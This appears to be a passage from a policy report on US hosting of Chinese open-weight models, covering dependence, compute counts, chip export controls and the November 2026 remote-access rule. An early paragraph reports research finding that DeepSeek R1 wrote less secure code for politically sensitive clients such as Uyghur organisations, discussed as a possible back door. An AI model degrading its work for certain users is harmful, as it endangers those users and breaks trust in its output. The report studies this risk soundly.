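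Code written by R1 comes closest to an example of such influence. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned certain topics sensitive in China. In ordinary requests, 19% of its replies had vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. R1 did worse when the researchers added, for instance, that the client was "run by Uyghurs". SecurityBrief UK reports that CrowdStrike stressed the effect appears only on average, not in every reply. The effect looks more like an accidental result of political training than a back door. An attacker could hardly rely on it, but a Uyghur organisation would still have good reason to avoid R1.

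NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies' best-known warning about these companies, accuses six Chinese developers of training their models on billions of tokens collected from American models, in breach of the American companies' terms. Its three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies look out for suspicious customers, alter the responses those customers receive and share what they learn. These measures would not make Qwen safer for a company that runs it in the United States, but they are relevant to how dependable the next Chinese models will be.

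### Dependence on the next release

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) makes the strongest case that foreign hosting leaves China with power over users of its models. Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, accepts that nobody can take back a weight file once it is public. But AI improves so fast that the file soon goes out of date, and its users need another. Sharma thinks countries become dependent because of "the next release they don't have".

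The comparison is with telecoms equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network and didn't ask it to liberalise its economy, which Western lenders would have done. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. By then Ethiopia depended on the network, and it regained some bargaining power only by bringing in a second Chinese supplier, Huawei. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, then had to find another $3 billion. After six years the work is still unfinished. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a back door in Huawei's equipment for spying. Sharma concludes that the power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to.

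The House committees make the same comparison and add that AI models are harder to trace than radio equipment. That is true, but models are also much easier to replace, as Sharma says. A ministry that can retrain its system on an American model within three months is, in the article's words, a "shopper", and the dependence is "shallow" for now.

The limited evidence on how easily companies can switch models supports this. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell and then rose sharply during 2026, so at least those customers change models readily. Hosts make switching easier by copying OpenAI's interface, and the free programs that run Chinese models also run American ones. Switching is harder for companies like Airbnb that have customised a model, because they would have to repeat the training and testing on a new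 one, though they would keep their training examples.

Switching costs also limit how much pressure China could apply. If Beijing stopped all its developers from releasing weights and offered to let them resume in return for a concession from other governments, a company that runs K3 could keep using it while competitors moved to better models. Once falling behind became more expensive than switching, the company would switch. Its government therefore has no reason to concede anything worth more than the cost of switching, which is close to nothing for most of DoorDash's models. China could apply more pressure if there were no good alternative. American closed models are good enough to be one, but they cost more and customers can't run them on their own servers.

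Chinese scholars use much the same reasoning to explain why open weights suit China. Cheung and Wang report these scholars' argument that China's government, banks and armed forces need to hold a model's weights because a foreign supplier can cut off a closed model at any time. Holding K3's weights likewise protects a Brazilian bank from being cut off by Beijing.

China's position as a supplier may be less secure than Huawei's was. The security agencies' advisory describes copying from American models as the core of Chinese developers' work and says that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. If the agencies are right, and American companies find ways to block the copying, the next Chinese releases could be later or worse. Customers waiting for those releases would then depend indirectly on American companies too.

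Sharma worries that if people keep building on Chinese models for years, customised versions, tools and trained engineers could accumulate faster than users can move them elsewhere. The large share of new derivatives based on Qwen is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the people who made them would find it hard to switch. A hobbyist who adapts Qwen over a weekend is no more committed than a customer who tries K3 for an hour. It would be better evidence if companies stayed with Chinese models after a cheaper or better alternative appeared, but so far the Chinese models have often been the cheaper option.

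### Chinese chips and clouds

Chinese models could also help sell Chinese hardware. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model that used an unfamiliar number format, which the company said was meant for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. A number format determines how a chip stores and multiplies a model's weights, and chips designed for a model's format can run that model more efficiently. When DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. Sharma sees this as an attempt to build an equivalent of CUDA, the Nvidia software that has kept many developers using Nvidia's chips.

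Cheung and Wang explain that publishing the weights helps these chipmakers because each can tune its chips to the model directly. But it helps Nvidia and AMD in the same way, as happened with K3. Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. Foreign hosting on American chips doesn't increase Huawei's sales. When Fireworks or Amazon serves K3, the money for hardware mostly goes to American chip companies, and engineers there get better at running Chinese models on American chips.

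To gain influence through hardware, China has to supply chips as well as models. Malaysia nearly agreed to this in 2025, when it launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington could easily press a government to drop a project that used Huawei hardware, but it could hardly have stopped Malaysians from downloading DeepSeek.

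China also has few chips to spare. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that Chinese factories can't make enough of them. If that ratio held for Nvidia's B300, a K3 service of the size recommended by umans.ai's engineers would need 128 Huawei chips instead of 32 B300s. Companies in China couldn't use those 128 chips. Controls on chipmaking machines and fast memory make this trade-off worse for China, so the case for controls remains strong in this area.

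Chinese companies are building a presence abroad in ways that need fewer chips. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, where it launched an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road programme. Customers that build their systems on Huawei's cloud will pay much more to leave it than they would to replace a model. But American companies run training programmes too, and many of Africa's sovereign AI projects rely on American clouds and grants.

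### Reputation and mistrust

Beijing may value the goodwill its models earn more than any of these forms of leverage. A developing country gets a strong model for free, and China gets the credit wherever the model runs. But China gets credit only if people know where the model came from, and the first customers of Cursor's Composer 2, for example, did not know it was built on a Chinese model. Governments and programmers will usually know, and they may be the people Beijing most wants to impress.

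Knowing that a model is Chinese can also put customers off. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote when Qwen 3 was new that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because they are Chinese. According to the explanation Willison relays in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, some of these companies would run the model entirely on their own premises and know that the weights can't send anything back to the developer. They still worry about back doors in the code it writes and about Chinese values affecting their business. Lambert works on a competing American open model, and Chinese models have gained many users since then, but his remark shows that hosting a model outside China doesn't satisfy every customer.

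Chinese developers give up control over their models partly to win acceptance abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An American customer who distrusts Zhipu may still use GLM through an American host, because that host keeps the data and Zhipu can't switch the model off. This also leaves Zhipu and Beijing with little leverage over the customer.

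Governments are cautious too. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, but Southeast Asia's main models are built on a mix of American and Chinese ones. Sharma reads this as a deliberate hedge against relying on either country, and suggests watching whether it continues.

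## What still depends on chips under Chinese control

Alibaba trained the Qwen model that Airbnb uses for customer service, but Airbnb controls what that copy is used for. Alibaba can't redirect it to debug Alibaba's own software, and the Chinese government can't use it to analyse satellite photos. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Airbnb's suppliers would use the same chips for something else.

Heim argued for chip controls on the grounds that ten times the computing power means ten times as many AI employees. But these employees add to a country's capacity only if someone in that country directs their work. Foreign hosting therefore spreads a Chinese product without adding to the AI labour China controls. The Chinese developer may also earn nothing from this use, whereas it would be paid for an ordinary export.

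American companies also serve foreign customers, and a Brazilian bank that uses OpenAI's model gets the benefit. But OpenAI controls the chips and could move them to its own research next week, so they are also a reserve of computing power for OpenAI. Moonshot has the same kind of reserve in the chips behind its own service, but not in the chips Fireworks uses to run K3, which Fireworks could switch to an American model at any time.

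Chinese firms can still use chips outside China, though. For example, a trading company in Shenzhen could buy K3 tokens from a host in Singapore. If enough Chinese customers did this, foreign hosts could add to China's computing capacity. How likely that is depends on the kind of work.

### How much computing power China has

The most detailed public count of China's compute is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, early 2026). It adds up chips from every source and converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100.

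| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that the research group Epoch AI had counted worldwide.

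Smuggling may account for more than this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways: from indictments and press reports of chips going missing abroad, and from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells. The combined median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known allegations alone total nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. SemiAnalysis's later figure is 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 and the equipment around it draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so this suggests more than a million H100s, in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.

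Rented chips are even harder to count because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper limit of 9 million H100e, which is all the capacity available for rent worldwide minus what American laboratories use. Reported deals add up to 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that. More recent estimates are similar. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an analyst who puts rented chips at about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese firms, and an IFP projection of about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026. IFP had projected 2.8 million for the end of 2027, but it did so before Washington restricted such rentals in November.

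China's own production is growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as all Chinese chipmakers had supplied by Zakaria's count, but less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory, which makes them better suited to processing prompts than generating replies, and many of the others rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

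Adding Huawei's 2026 output to Zakaria's total gives about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, not counting other Chinese chipmakers' output or chips smuggled in that year. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents if Beijing let them in.

These totals probably understate how much inference China can do. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their processors are slow. But the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, Zakaria's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The higher figure may be fairer for the deployment-scale argument, which is about serving models.

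In ChinaTalk's companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also arrived at 2.8 million, but the calculation counts much of the chips' idle time twice. Corvino estimated that inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment, raised this to 431,000 installed chips to allow for idle time, and added 128,000 for training. The total, about 558,000, already includes idle chips, but Corvino then divided it by 20%, the share of all China's chips thought to be working at a given moment. Training averages about 34,000 H100e over a year, so inference and training together keep about 271,000 busy at a time. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Zakaria's count of actual chips is a better guide than Corvino's estimate.

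China lacks chips more than it lacks data centres to put them in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The gap in AI computing power is much wider. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much as the whole Chinese AI industry. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing power of the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee.

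Serving the Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter would take between 5,000 and 30,000 H100s, or 0.2% to 1.1% of Zakaria's total. Tencent alone has a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

### Work inside China

Foreign hosts can do very little to serve the general public in China. A company that offers a chatbot there has to pass the internet regulator's political tests, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad. An American host would also gain little, because Chinese customers pay so little for generated text.

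Ordinary chat, however, takes few chips. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate Corvino uses for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, they would need closer to 16,000, which is still under 1% of China's total. ByteDance's Doubao can therefore serve its 345 million monthly users without coming close to using up the country's chips.

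Agents need far more computing power. In the umans.ai engineers' best test of K3, 16 B300s handled 64 requests at once, four per chip. If all of China's 2.8 million H100e did nothing else and worked as well as B300s with the same total computing power, they could run about 5 million K3 agents at a time, roughly one for every 150 people who work in China. Larger installations would do better than a small host's test, and a smaller model such as V4.1 Flash would do much better. Still, the deployment-scale argument is strongest for agents. Giving every office worker in China an AI agent would take many times more chips than China has, and a K3 service in Virginia doesn't help unless Chinese firms can use it.

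Some Chinese companies can buy tokens from foreign hosts. A Chinese carmaker's factory in Hungary could use a European host, and so could a small exporter in Shenzhen that didn't mind sending its documents abroad. The November rule targets rentals of significant computing power, so it may well not cover these purchases. There seem to be no public figures on how many tokens Chinese firms buy this way. Most firms probably buy at home, where the developers' own services are cheap and there is no foreign government to worry about. But if China's computing shortage got worse, more of them would have a reason to look abroad, and foreign hosts would relieve some of the pressure that chip controls are meant to create.

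China also has chips that it doesn't use well. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that demand from agents has caused shortages of advanced capacity while some older and weaker chips sit underused. Software often runs poorly on these chips, and nobody has matched them to suitable customers. An executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) also says that surplus and shortage coexist. Better software and scheduling could therefore give China more AI labour without new chips, though probably not enough to run K3 on a large scale.

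Government and military users have the strongest reasons to avoid foreign hosts. US law allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Chips rented abroad are good enough for training models or analysing intelligence, but autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site. At least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations have nevertheless sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Others prefer to own the hardware. Chinese universities with military links bought servers containing restricted chips, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Hoover Institution.

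Chip controls may do little to limit China's surveillance, military-related and industrial systems, for a reason unrelated to foreign hosting. Corvino estimates that these systems together keep about 45,000 H100e in constant use, but has less confidence in this figure than in any other. Even if the real number is several times higher, Beijing can make sure that the army and the police get their chips first, so a national shortage would mostly hurt companies like Moonshot.

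### Training the next model

A host that serves K3 does not help train K4. Training requires chips that the developer can program as it likes, and experiments that never become products take many more hours on them. Chinese companies rent some of these chips abroad. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A company can use rented chips only for as long as the contract and the law allow, but until then they are as useful for research as chips in China.

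Developers say the shortage affects them. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, rated it 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Yan also said that M4 was 55 times as efficient overall as the company's system of two months earlier, so even that gain had not removed the constraint. After the November rule, Tencent's president warned that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. Kok and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, and that start-ups may have to rent capacity from rivals such as Alibaba.

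Some training, as well as inference, has begun to run on Chinese-made chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. That would reduce Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia, but they would still need chips under their control just as much.

### Closed models and developers' apps

Foreign hosts can serve only models whose weights they have. Alibaba offers its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, and ByteDance doesn't publish the weights of Seedance, its video generator. The deployment-scale argument applies to these models just as it does to an American closed model. It applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro only for the two weeks before Moonshot published the weights.

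A developer could privately license a closed model to a foreign cloud company, which would serve it on its own chips. The developer would have to trust the company not to leak the weights. So far the large American clouds have had little need for such a deal, because they can get strong Chinese models free or for a share of sales.

Chinese developers could keep running their apps without their own AI chips. Moonshot's chat app stores users' files and conversations on ordinary servers, and only the model behind it needs many AI chips. Moonshot could keep the app and its users' data while paying Fireworks for tokens, much as Cursor bought tokens before it built its own model. Moonshot would lose much of its profit and would have to send users' prompts to an American company, but it would keep the customer relationship and could learn from how people use the app. Washington might object to this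 more than to ordinary hosting, because a Chinese company would be directing the work done on foreign chips.

### Does foreign hosting free chips for training?

Supporters of the decoupling claim can accept all this and still argue that foreign hosts add to China's computing capacity indirectly. When Fireworks serves a customer, Moonshot doesn't have to, so Moonshot can use more of its own chips for research.

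The size of this effect depends on how much traffic foreign hosts carry. On OpenRouter, they served at least 9 trillion tokens of the top Chinese models in the week to 22 November, which would take about 700 H100s. If they served all 111 trillion tokens, the middle estimate is 9,200 H100s and the high estimate is about 30,000. Foreign hosts also sell directly to customers, but nobody knows how much. The last row of the table covers the case where they serve ten times OpenRouter's traffic in total.

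To show what the chips could do, the table compares them with two training runs from 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year, so completing each training run in a year would take about 1,200 H100s for Qwen3-Max and about 40,000 for Grok 4.

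| What foreign hosts serve | H100s freed at most | Share of China's 2.8 million | Qwen3-Max runs per year | Grok 4 runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trillion tokens a week | 700 | 0.03% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 111 trillion, middle estimate | 9,200 | 0.3% | 8 | 0.2 |
| 111 trillion, high estimate | 30,000 | 1.1% | 25 | 0.75 |
| Ten times the middle estimate | 92,000 | 3.3% | 77 | 2.3 |

At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, the 111 trillion tokens would take about 826,000 chips. That rate is reasonable for a model like K3, and the umans.ai test gives a similar rate of about 1 million. But most of OpenRouter's traffic went to a much smaller model, and much of it was repeated text.

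Having 9,200 H100s would help a single developer a lot. That is enough to repeat the disclosed training run for DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in under two weeks. But it is a tiny share of China's total computing power, and well within the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled in.

The real number is probably lower than the table's, which is right only if Chinese developers would otherwise have served every one of these customers. Moonshot was turning customers away, and when Fireworks serves a customer Moonshot would have refused, no chip in China is freed. Hosting frees a chip only if the developer would otherwise have taken it from research to serve that customer, or if the developer sends existing customers to an outside host. Moonshot could send customers to a host, but it would give up about $22 in profit for every $100 of sales, even if the host paid it 30%.

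The freed chips may also be poorly suited to training. Corvino points out that training needs China's best chips, while H20s and many of Huawei's new chips are better suited to inference. They would still have some use in research. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, then learns from the ones that succeed.

Chips freed by foreign hosting are valuable to Moonshot only because it can't easily get more. If foreign hosting lets Chinese laboratories do more research with a fixed stock of chips, limits on that stock still determine how much research they can do, which partly supports the case for chip controls.

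### Royalties and outside improvements

Developers could use money from hosts to pay for more chips. A 30% share of OpenRouter's Chinese traffic would bring them about $170 million a year, enough to rent about 9,700 H100s all year at $2 an hour. That is slightly more than the middle estimate of the number of chips freed.

When the supply of chips is fixed, earning more money doesn't increase the total available to Chinese firms. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is already running at 98% of capacity, and Chinese firms now have trouble renting chips abroad. If Moonshot outbids MiniMax for the same Huawei chips, Moonshot gets more chips but the total stays the same. Royalties from models hosted abroad raise the total only when they pay for chips that would otherwise have gone to someone outside China, through smuggling or permitted imports and rentals, or when they help finance new factories.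 Export controls limit those imports and rentals, as well as the machines and memory that new factories need.

Improvements made outside China are harder for export controls to restrict. The independent programmer who made K3 run faster on H100s helped every owner of H100s, including those in China. Huawei has contributed a plug-in to vLLM that helps it work with Ascend chips, so some improvements that foreigners make to vLLM can benefit Chinese hardware too. American companies can also use these improvements, so the ratio between the amounts of work the two countries' chips can do hardly changes. But China's chips can do more work than before, and some uses, such as a hospital's, depend on that amount rather than on the ratio.

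### Open models in Chinese factories

Luong's *Two Loops* argues more broadly against relying on chip controls. The paper, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a digital loop and a physical one. In the digital loop, Chinese developers publish models, other people adapt them, and the developers build on one another's work. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers put the models to work and collect data that can't be scraped from the internet, and that data improves the next models. Luong thinks US controls mainly target the digital loop and are poorly suited to the physical one, which runs on small models and modest hardware.

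Airbnb's use of Qwen contributes little to either loop. Airbnb keeps its records, and it keeps its improvements to the model unless it publishes them. Foreign users contribute to the first loop when they publicly release a derivative or fix a bug, but they contribute almost nothing to the second.

Nearly all of the second loop's inference has to happen in China, often inside the factory. A camera that checks parts on an assembly line must get a result before the next part arrives, and the manufacturer won't want to send pictures of its products to a foreign host. But the work doesn't require many advanced chips. Suppose a factory camera takes one picture a second, and a 4-billion-parameter model processes each picture as 1,000 tokens. Each camera then requires 8 trillion operations per second. An H100 at 30% of its peak speed could handle about 37 such cameras, so a million cameras would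 need around 27,000 H100s, or 1% of China's computing power. In practice, factories can put a small, cheap chip beside each camera, and US controls on data-centre chips don't cover chips that weak.

The second loop is a problem for the deployment-scale argument, but it is unrelated to foreign hosting. If the most valuable AI turns out to be small models in factories, China can deploy it widely with the chips it has, even if nobody outside China downloads Qwen.

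There is less evidence that data from companies using Chinese models returns to the developers and improves later models. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million renminbi a year, about $140,000. This is evidence that the factory benefited, but not that its data reached Alibaba or improved the next Qwen. Luong also quotes the Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". A manufacturer has little reason to share data that its competitors could use. Beijing has let companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which may encourage them to collect it but could also make them less willing to give it away.

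Even where the data does flow, the loop needs large chips at some stage. The inspection model starts as a general model that Alibaba trained in a data centre. Engineers may also use a large model to label the factory's pictures or generate extra examples. Retraining a small model takes little computing power, but training a better base model takes a lot. Chip controls could therefore slow how fast factory AI improves without doing much to stop its spread.

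Agents that write software or do research are different because they use large models and enormous numbers of tokens. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand for computing grows, and estimates that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. How much chips under Chinese control matter depends a good deal on whether AI's main benefits come from such agents or from cheap models on assembly lines.

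| What China could gain | How far foreign hosting replaces Chinese chips | What still needs chips under Chinese control |
|---|---|---|
| National capacity | Very little. Hosts may free a few thousand chips for research, and some Chinese firms can buy tokens abroad. | Training, government and military work, services for the Chinese public, and most agents that work for Chinese firms |
| Revenue | Partly. A developer can earn up to about 30% of a host's sales if its licence requires payment and the host agrees. | Full-price sales of the developer's own service, closed models, and Alibaba's cloud business |
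| Influence | Mostly, where it comes from wide use and goodwill. Hosts can spread a model without any Chinese chips. | New releases that keep users interested, and exports of Chinese hardware and cloud services |

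## Who could interrupt foreign hosting

The US government could stop American companies from serving Chinese models, and the Chinese government or the developers could stop publishing new ones. By early December 2026, none of them had. The US government had instead restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips outside China, a separate arrangement that is easy to confuse with foreign hosting.

### The remote-access rule

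For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download.

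Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *Trump administration moves to restrict China from indirect access to AI technology* (2026). Nanos and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but was back by 4 December.

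The new rule followed the resignation within days. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau published the full text as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

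The rule regulates the rental of computing power through controls on the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power "to or for" a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The owner or operator of an overseas data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

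A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

This limit restricts training much more than inference. With 760 H100s, repeating the training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. But the same chips could serve more than 10 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash a week, based on the middle estimate of how much hardware that model needs.

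The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work as one system. Copies of a model that answer separate requests can run in separate places, unlike a training run, which needs closely connected chips. DeepSeek could in principle have served all 65 trillion weekly tokens of its October version from seven unlinked data centres, each just under the limit. But other Chinese tenants might use up part of a data centre's allowance, and BIS might consider the sites linked if DeepSeek spread its traffic among them. The comment period closes on 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment before then on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites.

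The rule covers inference. BIS presents it mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but also refers to "training or running" them, and the licence depends on how much computing power the Chinese company gets. The only use BIS exempts is commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Moonshot therefore can't avoid the rule by using rented chips only to answer customers' requests.

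### Hosts of Chinese models under the rule

Fireworks doesn't seem to need a licence to serve K3. It is an American company that sells computing power to its own customers, and Moonshot gets none of it. The licence test is where the company using the chips has its headquarters, and BIS does not mention where the model comes from. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick note that such hosting continues despite the rule.

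The words "to or for" make the rule less clear for some arrangements. If Moonshot kept its chat app but paid an overseas host to generate the answers, the host would be providing computing power to a Chinese company, and the rule would probably apply above the limit. The rule is harder to interpret when a host pays Moonshot a share of its sales. A government lawyer could argue that the host runs K3 partly for Moonshot, although the chips serve the host's customers and Moonshot can't direct them. The rule also covers indirect access, so a host that sold enough tokens to companies in Shenzhen might need a licence whichever model it served.

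BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil likely routes for diverting chips, so most shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence. Shipments to American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. A Malaysian company that wants new Nvidia chips to serve Qwen has to apply for a licence, while Amazon can expand its data centres in Jakarta and São Paulo, where it already sells DeepSeek models, without one. The rule may therefore shift the hosting of Chinese models towards American companies, which Washington can regulate more easily.

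The rule also gives Chinese developers another reason to rely on outside hosts, because it makes chips harder to rent. But it could hurt foreign hosting later by slowing the development of new models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies, along with the government, are clamping down on tactics Chinese developers have long relied on.

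The licence requirement probably has a gap for data centres in the United States. It applies when someone exports chips or changes how they are used abroad, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may fall outside the rule. Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. Like the November rule, the bill concerns who uses the chips, so it would not by itself stop an American company from running a Chinese model.

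### What Washington could do to hosts

In July 2026, news reports described how Washington could act more directly against Chinese models by making hosts liable for the models they serve, putting the developers on the Entity List, imposing sanctions on them, or barring government agencies from buying services that use their models. In a letter, industry signatories opposed broad restrictions. None of these options seems to have stopped American companies from serving these models to private customers by early December, and Amazon was selling K3 in late November. The House committees' report that month put political pressure on companies that use Chinese models, but it has no legal force.

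The Entity List would probably do little to interrupt foreign hosting. It names foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025, and American hosts have continued to serve its GLM models. The listing restricts what American companies can send to Zhipu, whereas a host that downloads GLM is receiving technology from Zhipu. The listing can still slow the development of Zhipu's next model by making chips harder to get.

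Full sanctions, which the Treasury administers, would go further because they forbid nearly all dealings with the named company. Hosts could no longer pay Moonshot or sign partnership agreements with it. K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, Amazon couldn't sell access without violating either the sanctions or the licence, even if it could still legally download the weights. A permissively licensed model would not have this problem. Moonshot could drop the requirement, but it would then lose its claim to a share of the sales.

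Liability could discourage companies from hosting Chinese models even if dealings with China remained legal. A host that had to pay when an agent it served leaked a customer's passwords, for instance, would have to test the model, add filters or buy insurance. Large hosts would probably be the first to drop risky models because they have the most to lose in court. But a law that applied only to Chinese models would be hard to justify if an American open-weight model had the same security weakness, and a law that applied to both would also make American open models more expensive to serve.

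A procurement ban could affect private hosting, depending on how Congress wrote it. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from their own devices in 2025, which did not affect private hosts. The 2019 defence spending law went further against Huawei and ZTE, barring agencies from buying the two companies' equipment and from contracting with businesses that used it as an important part of their own systems. A similar rule for AI models would make Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government, choose between its federal contracts and its catalogue of Chinese models. Amazon would surely keep the contracts, but a small host with no government customers could ignore the rule.

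### Why a contract is easier to block than a download

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency. Congress amended it in 1988 to stop presidents from using it to restrict the import or export of information and informational materials. The law gives books, films and photographs as examples, and a 1994 amendment extended the protection to any format.

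No court seems to have decided whether a model's weights count as informational material. Developers post them as files that anyone can read or copy, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the government could argue that K3's weights are more like a machine than a book, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, while hardly anyone downloads 1.56 terabytes of weights to read them.

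In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use an emergency powers law to ban transactions with TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the app carried videos and other informational materials. But in 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on the same law to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That software has deep access to a customer's computer and receives regular updates from the company. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer, so it would be harder to ban on the same grounds.

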